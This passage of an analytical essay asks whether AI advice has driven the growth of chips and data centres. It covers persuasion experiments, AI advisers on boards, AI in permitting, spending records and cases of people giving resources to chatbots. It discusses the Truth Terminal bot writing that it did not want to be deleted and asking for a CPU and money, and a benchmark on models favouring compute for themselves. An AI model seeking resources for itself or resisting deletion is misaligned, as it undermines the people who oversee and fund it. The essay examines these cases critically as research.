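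The conversations that changed opinions the most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Including a lot of information helped change people's opinions but had no special advantage for getting them to act. The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among those who did not. If this held for companies, an AI adviser would affect chip orders more among directors who already wanted to expand than among sceptical ones. The directors who already wanted to expand would also be the most likely to order the chips without any advice.

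*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions on policy by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The advantage seems to come from volume, as the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a further experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

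These trials show what AI can do when somebody tells it what to argue for. They provide little evidence about how often it persuades people without such instructions. Even in the DeepMind condition without manipulative tactics, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal. The participants were also members of the public paid to take part, and their tasks took a few minutes and cost little. A large order for chips usually involves several people, other sources of advice and far more money.

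### The missing link to compute

The studies of tilt measure what models write, but not how it affects people who might act on it. The persuasion trials do measure effects on people, but in them the researchers give the model its aim. The experiment in which executives consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price comes closest to combining the two approaches, because it measured the executives' forecasts and nobody told ChatGPT to promote the company. But the executives did not buy anything, and a higher Nvidia share price does not give ChatGPT more chips to run on.

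No experiment published so far appears to test whether AI advice changes real purchases of compute, or whether a model's advice changes when the purchase would add to its own resources. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a guaranteed payoff and a gamble with even odds. The prompts described payoffs of money, game tokens or cores of graphics processors (the kind of chip that runs most AI), which could go to a user, another model or the model itself.

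Many of the newest models chose by plain arithmetic, and the type of payoff made little difference. This gives no sign of a special interest in hardware, but it is weak evidence against one. The experiment measured willingness to take risks, and a model that valued every additional processor core equally would make the same choices as one that only calculated averages. The experiment also involved no advice to people. A direct test would have to vary what the adviser stands to gain and record what people buy.

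Nobody has run such an experiment yet, so the sizes of the known effects can only suggest what to expect. Suppose a model overstates demand for chips by 10%, about as much as an AI title raised predicted salaries, and the invented company's directors give its forecast the same weight as their own judgement. They would then order 12,600 chips instead of 12,000. That is far short of the 20,000 in the example, and few companies could distinguish the extra 600 from an ordinary forecasting error. But if many companies consulted similar models, the same 5% increase at each would add up to a great many chips.

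## Where AI already takes part in decisions about compute and energy

An AI system can influence decisions about chips and power only if its output reaches the people who make those decisions, directly or through somebody else's report. Suppose the invented company plans a data centre for its 20,000 chips. Somebody forecasts demand, the board approves the project, and investors or lenders provide the money. Somebody also has to design the chips, and the company needs a site, permits, a grid connection and staff to run the data centre.

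An AI system can have any of three roles in a project to expand compute or energy. It can carry out a task that a person has chosen, such as checking a form, supply information that a person weighs, such as a demand forecast, or propose the choice itself, such as how many chips to order. Carrying out a task can make a project faster or cheaper, but only information and proposals can change anyone's judgement about whether to go ahead. Even these may have no effect, because a board can read a forecast and ignore it.

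### Forecasts and boards

Electricity companies already use machine learning to forecast demand, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of articles from the trade publication Utility Dive. Developers usually train these models to match measured demand, so a persistent bias in the forecasts would show up as error. This check is weaker for data centres because they add large loads all at once and have a short history.

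Utility Dive reports that in September 2026 New York's regulator gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. The order covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so the lists could help show where AI informs a choice and where it proposes one. Similar lists from companies that buy chips would largely show where AI takes part in decisions about compute.

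The only evidence on company boards comes from surveys, which seem to disagree. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), based on 531 governance professionals, reports that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) gives a figure of 82% for 104 directors of US public companies, up from 66% nine months earlier. Both OnBoard and Diligent, which published Nolen's article, sell software to boards. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) instead surveyed company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff, mostly at 92 public companies. Of those at public companies who answered the question, 71% did not know whether their board had used AI for its meetings.

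Both results could be right, because staff may not see what directors do on their own devices. Nearly half of Nolen's directors had heard of board members using publicly available AI tools for board work. Some of Deloitte's respondents also suggested that managers or governance staff were using AI to prepare board papers. Directors who truthfully report that they don't use AI may therefore have read a good deal of AI-written text without noticing.

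How directors use AI matters more than whether they use it. Corporate Board Member's *AI in the boardroom* (2025) found that half used it to prepare for meetings, 17% to screen mergers and acquisitions, and 13% for predictive analysis. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a survey by the business school NHH, found that 40% used it to read and summarise board papers and 19% for strategic scenario planning. NHH had no board software to promote, but its 777 respondents chose to take part and 57% used AI daily, so it warns of a bias towards people already interested in AI. Even summarising can affect a decision, because a director who reads only the summary has to judge the project from it.

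Surveys give very different impressions of how readily executives defer to AI. The Capgemini Research Institute asked executives what they tend to do when AI contradicts their judgement. Only 1% said they followed its recommendation, while 16% overrode it, 27% discussed it with their team, and the rest went back to the AI with their own reasoning or a request for a new analysis. Yet 44% of top US executives would reverse a planned decision based on AI input, according to research by the software company SAP that Solis cites. The surveys asked different questions, and an executive might be willing to change course for a good reason but rarely do so. Capgemini and SAP both sell AI products or services, so they benefit when executives are willing to listen to AI.

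A more basic problem is that people often cannot tell what influenced them, like the directors in the invented example. Asking about disagreement also fails to detect cases where AI encourages executives to do what they already favoured, as it did with supporters in the petition experiments.

Forecasts of AI use need even more caution. In IBM's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), chief executives expected AI to make 48% of operational decisions by 2030, nearly double the current share. IBM sells AI, so it has an interest in high forecasts, and operational decisions may not include whether to build a data centre.

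### Investors and a voting board member

The closest documented link between an AI adviser and large investments in compute is at MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. In 2025 it introduced Ain, an AI system for its board and investment committee. The Capgemini Research Institute describes Ain as an observer that draws on internal and external data to support investment decisions and risk assessments. The newspaper Aletihad reported that, in the same year, MGX invested further in a data-centre company that is helping to build sites for Stargate, a major AI infrastructure project. MGX and its partners also announced that they would acquire another data-centre company, Aligned Data Centers, and its board discussed building more gigawatt-scale sites in the United States.

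Ain's role is to supply information, which could change the committee's judgement. But no published account links its advice to any of these investments, and MGX had plenty of commercial reasons to make them. An investigator would want to know what Ain recommended on Aligned, and whether the committee had already decided before consulting it.

Agreement between people and an AI adviser doesn't show whether the AI influenced their decision. At the investment firm General Atlantic, an AI system called Ada sits on the investment committee without a vote and agrees with the human members 80–90% of the time, according to the Capgemini Research Institute. Ada could have persuaded them, or it could have learned their habits from the 45 years of deal data it analyses. The cases where they disagree would be more informative, particularly if the members recorded their views before and after hearing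 Ada's.

Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has given an AI system called SKAI a vote on strategic and financial matters. The fund owns energy companies, and large infrastructure projects were on the agenda at SKAI's first meeting, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

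A vote does more than propose a choice, but it changes the outcome only if the other votes are evenly split or the AI's position persuades other members. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* reports that SKAI took part in six meetings but does not give its votes. It also explains that SKAI analyses the board's decisions since 2008. This might lead SKAI to repeat the fund's past preferences. SKAI runs on a national supercomputer, so a vote on expanding that machine would be worth examining closely.

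Companies that choose data-centre sites and banks that finance data centres have little reason to publish their software's recommendations. A lack of public reports of AI use in these decisions would therefore be weak evidence that AI plays no part in them.

### Grid connections, chips and daily operation

Most AI tools for grid connection deal with new power plants, which help data centres only indirectly. PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses tools from Google and from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company. One of them, HyperQ, checks whether an application to connect a power plant meets the requirements and flags errors. According to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, it can process applications of up to 6,000 pages and does in minutes what normally takes weeks. People chose this task, and it doesn't involve advising anyone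 on how much power to build.

Software at another grid operator, MISO, saved even more time. pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) quotes a federal energy commissioner as saying that the software took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years, with "largely similar results". But the commissioner called the software an automation solution, and it may not use AI. Counting all automation as AI in surveys and announcements will overstate how much AI takes part in decisions about compute and energy.

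Faster checks alone also don't explain why more plants get connected. PJM began reforming its process in July 2023, nearly two years before it announced its work with Google (PJM, 2025). Projects with about 54 gigawatts of capacity have since got through its studies, and PJM says their progress now depends on permits, supply chains and financing.

National Grid, a utility in New York, uses a tool called GridCARE to help free up connection capacity for customers with large loads, such as data centres, according to Utility Dive. If the utility relies on the tool's estimate of spare capacity, an overestimate could lead to a connection that engineers would otherwise have refused or delayed.

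AI systems do propose choices in chip design. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had suggested a simpler arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip, which engineers adopted after checking it. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Both proposals gave Google more compute for its money, but neither concerned how much to buy. Engineers could also test them straight away, whereas a board may wait years to find out whether a demand forecast was right.

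AI is also used in the daily running of power plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes an assistant for commercial nuclear plants that Atomic Canyon developed with industry bodies. Nearly all 94 US reactors could adopt AI in 2026, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). This adoption is broad, but a plant's staff can use an assistant every day without consulting it on whether to build another reactor.

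### Public comments that may not come from the public

Officials often invite public comments before deciding on a permit. AI makes it easy to write thousands of them, but proving that someone has used it this way is harder. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* (Bowling, 2026) describes an investigation into 17,419 comments on an air permit for an Oracle and OpenAI data centre. About 60% contained the same supportive form letter, and they came from some 9,000 internet addresses. About 4,700 comments, most of them opposed to the permit, came from 17 addresses.

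The state's attorney general concluded that a large share of the comments did not come from "members of the public acting on their own", but did not establish who was responsible. Bowling reports no allegation that AI wrote them. Residents had complained that supportive comments appeared under their names after canvassers for the project approached them, which suggests a method that did not depend on AI.

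AI's role in a dispute over gas heaters in Southern California is just as uncertain. Regulators there received more than 20,000 comments against rules to phase down sales of the heaters, then rejected the rules 7 to 5. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the firm behind the comments advertises an AI-powered platform but denies using AI to write them. Its chief executive said the comments came from outreach to more than half a million people, according to Government Technology. The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies, three of them from people who knew nothing about the letters. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and any fake comments could have been written without AI.

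If a lobbyist has an AI system write comments to officials, the system carries out a task for the lobbyist and gives the officials information. Any slant comes from the lobbyist's instructions. Finding out whether AI changed the decision would require comparing its comments with the form letters the lobbyist would otherwise have sent.

### Permits as the hard case

AI-assisted permitting is hard to classify because it may greatly speed up expansion while doing only what people asked. US agencies must study the environmental effects of major federal actions, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government laboratory, has built a set of AI tools called PermitAI to help them. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test the laboratory ran with OpenAI, in which AI agents drafted sections of environmental impact statements. The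 102 test cases came from published statements, and 19 experts set the tasks. The laboratory mentions new data centres among the projects that can require such statements.

The measured savings in drafting were modest. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* reports that drafters saved one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. If drafting took ten months of a two-year review, that would shorten the review by at most six weeks.

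Claims about nuclear licensing are bolder. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that an AI tool turned a safety analysis for a generic reactor design into a 208-page draft of licensing documents in one day, which would normally take a team four to six weeks. The deputy chief AI officer of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has to approve real applications, said that AI was shortening reviews, by months according to *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026).

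But reviews were getting faster for other reasons. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews, better management and other administrative changes with cutting up to eight months from construction permit schedules. People had also demanded faster reviews. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) traces the changes to a 2024 law and a series of executive orders. One order gives the commission 18 months to decide on applications, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025), which also mentions that data centres are looking for power.

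If AI makes permits cheaper and quicker, companies will build some data centres they would otherwise have dropped, and AI systems will get more compute. AI would then be a cause of the expansion, as a better excavator would be, but the expansion is still human-driven as long as no AI output has changed anyone's view of whether a project is worthwhile or acceptable. Politicians wanted faster permits, officials chose the tools, and companies responded to lower costs.

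The classification changes if officials rely on what the AI wrote, because text that one person ordered as a task then becomes information for another. A draft that understated a data centre's water use could lead officials to approve a project they would have refused, which would be at least by-product influence. The same applies to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's tool for public comments, which summarises them, extracts concerns and sorts them into categories. The laboratory reports an average time saving of 94% and results "generally" similar to those of experts, but an official who reads only the summary may never learn of an objection that the tool left out.

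Human review is the main protection. In the nuclear test, an expert checked the AI's draft and found it rigorous. But the Department of Energy plans to add an AI agent that checks AI-generated documents against the regulator's guidance, and the NRC plans to use AI in its own licensing work. If these systems tended to miss the same things, an omission in an application could pass both checks. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* lists a tool to record and resolve discrepancies as a near-term priority. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting* calls for public oversight of PermitAI but accepts that some of its tools could be useful to the public.

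The companies that supply these tools also stand to gain from faster approvals. OpenAI helped test the drafting agents, and Microsoft, which needs power for its own data centres, worked with Idaho National Laboratory (2025) on nuclear applications. Their commercial interest is enough to explain their involvement, and it could lead them to tolerate drafts that understate the effects of data centres. Reviewers could check for this bias by having the same system draft statements for data centres and for mines or factories with similar effects. If the drafts understated the harm only for data centres, reviewers would have a reason to examine the system's instructions and training.

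## What the record of spending on chips and power shows

Company accounts and chip sales reflect the combined result of all decisions to expand, including the many in which outsiders cannot see what advice the directors took. They can be used to test the human-driven explanation, because growth that serves people's own aims should speed up and slow down with those aims and with the money available.

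### Spending, chips and electricity

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which is what they pay for long-lasting assets such as data centres and servers. Their total passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January, the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion over the whole of 2026, and by October they planned to spend $720–740 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%.

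Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the 2023 surge in sales. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

Electricity use is growing more slowly, partly because newer chips do more computing with the same power. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, though use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The agency expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity demand. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people increasingly use AI for tasks such as making videos, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple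 text reply.

### Why companies and governments are building

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of the progress in AI so far to growing compute. A developer that wants a more capable model therefore has reason to buy more chips, whatever its current models recommend.

Companies also need chips to serve their customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not keep up with demand and that its paying customers faced usage limits and outages. More generally, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

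Fear of losing to rivals adds to the pressure to spend. Axios points out that AI developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. If they buy too much, their profit margins shrink, and if they buy too little, they cannot serve customers, who may leave.

Credit has allowed developers to build far more than they could pay for with their own money. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, agreed to cover much of the lenders' possible loss on $30 billion of that debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest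 on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the unprotected part, which would also be repaid last. The supplier in the invented example also gained when its customers bought more chips, but Broadcom needed no AI system to encourage the purchase.

Governments have helped too. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*, which opposes the expansion, reports that at least ten US states each lose more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centres, including Texas, which lost over $1 billion in 2025. The institute also links the boom to the military and defence industries and notes that the federal government has opened public land to data centres. *Maybe there is no AI bubble* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that some governments want AI for surveillance and might rescue the industry if investors lost faith. These are critics' accounts of what governments want, and officials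 would describe their aims differently.

Stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, as the example of the invented company showed. But outages, loan terms and tax exemptions do not depend on what anyone says about their motives, and together they give companies ample reason to expand without any AI influence.

### Growth that began before chatbots

Compute was growing long before any AI system could hold a persuasive conversation. Human Progress, a website on long-term trends, reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 21 months until around 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. AlexNet, a breakthrough image-recognition system from 2012, could not recommend anything. At one doubling every six months, training compute would have grown about a millionfold between AlexNet and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers were responding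 to how well the systems performed, without any system having to argue for more chips.

Total spending, by contrast, accelerated. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the yearly capital spending of the largest cloud and data-centre companies at $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023 and $777 billion in 2026, though the 2026 figure must include some forecasting. Spending therefore grew by about 17% a year from 2020 to 2023 and by about 72% a year from 2023 to 2026. Someone who suspected AI influence could point out that the steep rise came just after millions of people, including executives, began talking to chatbots.

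But ChatGPT also gave companies a product that huge numbers of people wanted to use. Customer demand and AI advice became plausible causes of spending at almost the same time, so timing alone can't tell us which one drove it. The growth had continued for a decade before 2022 without AI advice, so AI advice did not start it, though it could have added to the later acceleration.

### Slower growth while models improved

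Chip purchases have grown more slowly as models have become more capable, whereas one might expect faster growth if AI influence drove the purchases. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown within the later period, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

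This is weak evidence against AI influence, because factories could not make chips fast enough to meet demand, so production limited sales. Epoch AI found that the main limits on production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. If AI advice had doubled every company's orders while the factories were already sold out, waiting lists and prices would have risen, but the number of chips sold would have stayed much the same.

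Orders are a better guide to what buyers want. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. These commitments cover inventory and energy as well as computing equipment. They suggest that Google wants much more capacity than it can get now, but they don't show why.

A falling growth rate can also hide rising purchases. Suppose chipmakers sell 1 unit of computing power in one year, 6 the next, and 15 the year after. Growth slows from sixfold to 2.5-fold, but the annual increase in sales rises from 5 units to 9.

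Chip sales also don't measure how much AI systems benefit. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. If AI systems benefit from having more copies running, that benefit has grown faster than the stock of chips.

### Whether plans follow the money

Companies that expand for their own benefit should cut back when expansion becomes less profitable or harder to finance. Money has become tighter. At five large technology companies, capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, has been growing by about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 if both trends continued. The companies would then have to use savings, borrow or sell new shares to keep increasing their spending. Fitzgerald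 found that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had fallen by 70% in a year.

In October, both Amazon and Google said they would spend more in 2027, even though Amazon's results had disappointed investors. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The companies were still profitable, expected more customers and could borrow, so their plans do not show indifference to money. The lenders behind Anthropic's project also paid attention to financial risk, charging more where they had less protection.

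Quartz reports the cancellation of a lease that OpenAI had signed for 1.2 gigawatts of capacity for its Stargate project. The AI Now Institute says that Microsoft withdrew from several data-centre projects because they did not make financial sense. These withdrawals fit the human-driven explanation, but they are small compared with the rise in total spending.

A tougher test began in November 2026, when AI shares fell sharply. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall partly to worries about financing and returns on AI spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had announced their plans in October, before the fall, so those plans cannot show how the companies responded to it. The IEA had already warned that data centres now rely so heavily on outside funding that the pace of building will be sensitive to market sentiment.

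Cuts after the fall would support the human-driven explanation but would not rule out AI influence, because a company under AI influence would also have to stop buying when it ran out of credit. If the companies made no cuts, that would not show AI influence either, because they have signed long contracts and fear losing ground to rivals.

Wall Street's average forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). But the company plans that Fitzgerald lists for January already totaled at least $640 billion. If the two totals cover roughly the same companies, outside analysts raised their forecasts after the companies had already planned the higher spending. This is weak evidence against the idea that inflated public forecasts pushed the companies into spending more, although their boards also read private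 forecasts.

### Restraint and opposition

People sometimes decide to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A developer that does this can clearly still slow the immediate growth of its systems.

But delaying a training run does not cancel an order for chips. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. A company short of capacity can also use the chips to serve customers during the delay. The delay is therefore evidence against AI systems controlling Anthropic, a possibility few people would have suspected, but it is weak evidence about whether AI advice makes the company's orders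 somewhat larger.

Many communities also oppose data centres, according to the IEA, and the AI Now Institute urges towns to restrict them and states to pause construction. Residents may face noise, air pollution and higher electricity bills, while a running data centre may employ only a few dozen people. Their opposition fits the view that people follow their own interests, but it does not help explain the purchases, because the people who object are rarely the ones who order chips.

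### The dispute over a bubble

Sceptics argue that spending has run far ahead of proven demand. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, compares actual AI revenue of roughly $50–100 billion with the $600 billion a year that David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculates is needed to justify AI infrastructure. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

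Revenue has been growing fast, however. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. These two companies alone were earning at a rate of over $70 billion a year, so the bottom of Dubach's range is out of date. Their combined revenue is still far below $600 billion, and spending has been rising too.

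Some of the apparent demand may also be inflated. Quartz describes cloud companies and chip suppliers that invest in AI startups, which then spend the money on cloud services and chips, so the investors' own money funds part of the rise in their sales. Quartz also cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due in 2026 were under construction, so counting announcements as growth would greatly overstate it.

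Demand forecasts can be too high for similarly ordinary reasons. The AI Now Institute argues that electricity companies gain from high forecasts because these attract investors, and that data-centre developers often ask several electricity companies for power but use only one. If each company counts the request, one data centre appears in several forecasts. Human decisions alone could therefore produce a forecast as inflated as the one in the invented example.

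Overbuilding can even be sensible. Suppose a company loses $3 in profit for each unit of demand it cannot serve and $1 for each unit of capacity that stands idle. To minimize its average loss, it should build enough capacity to have a 75% chance of meeting all demand. If its estimates are accurate, it will have idle chips about three times out of four, even though it made no mistake and took no bad advice.

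### Booms in technologies that could not talk

Earlier booms serve as a rough control because they show how investors behave when a promising technology cannot advise them. In the 1840s, British investors backed far more railways than traffic could pay for, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of track that nobody built. Many investors lost heavily. By common estimates, railway building took more than 5% of Britain's national income in its peak year, a much larger share than the 1.4% of US GDP that now goes into computing infrastructure.

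The fibre boom of the late 1990s is a closer parallel, because it also depended on forecasts of demand for computing and communication. Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers would use for years. Executives and officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. People spread this false claim without language models, and it helped to justify enormous investments.

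Kayser-Bril reports a similar comparison by the historian of technology Martin Schmitt. Investors put about $100 billion into American "new economy" internet companies in 2000 and a comparable sum into US AI companies in 2025, although other ways of counting give different results. Kayser-Bril also gives the example of cars, which many people in central Europe saw until the 1930s as dangerous and as a symbol of the contempt of the rich. Politicians and industrialists nevertheless built motorways, offered tax incentives and dismantled the alternatives, until living without a car became almost impossible. Cars multiplied because people reshaped their surroundings to suit them, so a technology can spread this way without any agency of its own.

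Historians pay most attention to the most spectacular booms, so these cases do not show how often people overbuild. They also differ from AI in what investors expected to gain. But they do show that people can overshoot demand on a huge scale without help from the technology they are buying. Overshooting is therefore not much more likely with AI influence than without it, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of that influence. Filling every new data centre with paying customers would not rule out AI influence either, because an accurate AI forecast could still have persuaded a hesitant board to build.

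### Influence that looks like ordinary demand

The human-driven explanation accounts for the start of the growth, its large swings and its excesses. But the spending record cannot rule out an AI system that works through the same incentives as everyone else. Such a system would persuade a board by making expansion look more profitable, so its influence would be greatest when credit was cheap and customers were plentiful. If AI mainly persuades executives who already want to expand, as the petition experiments suggest, its influence would also weaken as their reasons for expanding weakened.

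The effect of AI advice could also be large in dollars and still impossible to see in the totals. If AI advice raised every order by 5%, as in the earlier calculation for the invented company, and the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, about $35 billion of that would be due to AI advice. That is roughly what Meta spent in the third quarter. But the four companies' plans for the year rose by more than twice that amount between January and October, for reasons that include new customers, better access to credit and competition. Nothing in their accounts would identify the part that came from AI advice.

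An AI system could create the demand that appears to explain the spending. If a chatbot learned to keep users talking longer, its developer would report more use and revenue, and perhaps more outages. The developer would then have a sound commercial reason to order chips, and would attribute the order to customer demand in its accounts.

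## Cases in which people gave resources to AI systems

Company accounts don't show why a particular person gave resources to an AI system, but a few people who did so have explained their reasons in public. One well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen. It doesn't show how often it happens, because people report the strange cases and have no reason to report a chatbot's request that nobody answered. A handful of cases also can't explain the industry's spending. The best-known gift to a chatbot was $50,000, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 15 million times as much in 2026.

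### Truth Terminal

The gift went to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, a web designer in New Zealand, built it on Llama, an openly available model from Meta. The online publication Pirate Wires describes how it got its personality. In early 2024, Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude talking to each other endlessly, and in one conversation they invented a mock religion about an obscene image from the early web. He then tried to train a model to talk like him, but a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse a request. The new model wrote crude, funny, attention-seeking posts, and also wrote that it did not want to be deleted.

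In July 2024, the bot had a public exchange with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot refused to be bought. Andreessen then suggested a grant and asked what it needed. The bot asked for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000–15,000 for further training, and $20,000–30,000 as a financial reserve. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* adds that it also asked for a "token of appreciation" for its creator. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

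The bot therefore asked for compute, though the largest priced item in its request was the reserve. It is less clear who first brought up money. In the exchange, Andreessen proposed a grant before the bot named any sums. But in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), an edited version of a podcast, he recalls that the bot had already been posting that it needed funds, partly to buy graphics processors.

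Ayrey gained at least as much as the bot did. He had created its bitcoin wallet, and Andreessen acknowledged on the podcast that the grant amounted to sending money to Ayrey. The only purchase Andreessen mentioned was $1,000 to Ayrey for a tool that let the bot generate images. Much more money came after an anonymous person launched a digital coin named after the mock religion in October and the bot endorsed it. Agnew reports in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the bot's holdings of the coin were soon worth over a million dollars. Other people donated coins of their own for an ordinary human reason, hoping that the attention would raise the price.

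Ayrey also had a large part in what the bot posted. According to DL News, he has confirmed that he controls its account and has said that he deleted only two posts. That number understates his role because it leaves out the text he never posted. In the interview with Agnew, he said that he chooses among the model's possible continuations and follows the ones he finds most novel. He also said that the bot's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf.

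Andreessen said in October that he had given the money to the bot and its creator, without conditions, to support independent AI research. On the podcast he added that he found the posts very funny and that his firm was already making small grants to independent hackers. He gave these reasons after the coin had made headlines and he wanted to distance himself from it, but his firm's later grants fit his account. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, list Ayrey among the recipients of a new round of grants, along with two other people who experiment with the limits of AI models.

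By-product influence is the best explanation for the gift. Without the bot's posts, Andreessen would probably never have noticed Ayrey, so its output very likely changed a decision. But he was attracted by the bot's humour, which came from a coding mistake Ayrey made before there was any prospect of money.

The request for a processor is harder to classify. It could reflect a goal, but a model trained on attempts to get Claude to break its rules might well write like an AI that wants its freedom, whether or not doing so brought it resources. Ayrey may also have preferred such posts because they were entertaining. If most of the continuations he rejected also asked for money or hardware, the tendency belonged to the model, but if few did, his choices produced much of it. Another useful test is whether the bot still asked for money when money could not buy it hardware.

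*Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events* makes the much stronger claim that the case demonstrates that AI can manipulate markets. The bot's endorsement probably did help the coin, but a person had launched it, and another person's exaggeration also helped to sell it. DL News reports that the price doubled on a day when an X account known for alarming posts about AI told its followers that the bot had "spawned" the coin. Many readers apparently concluded, wrongly, that an AI had created its own currency.

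### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Many more people took part in the campaigns for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but OpenAI retired the model as planned.

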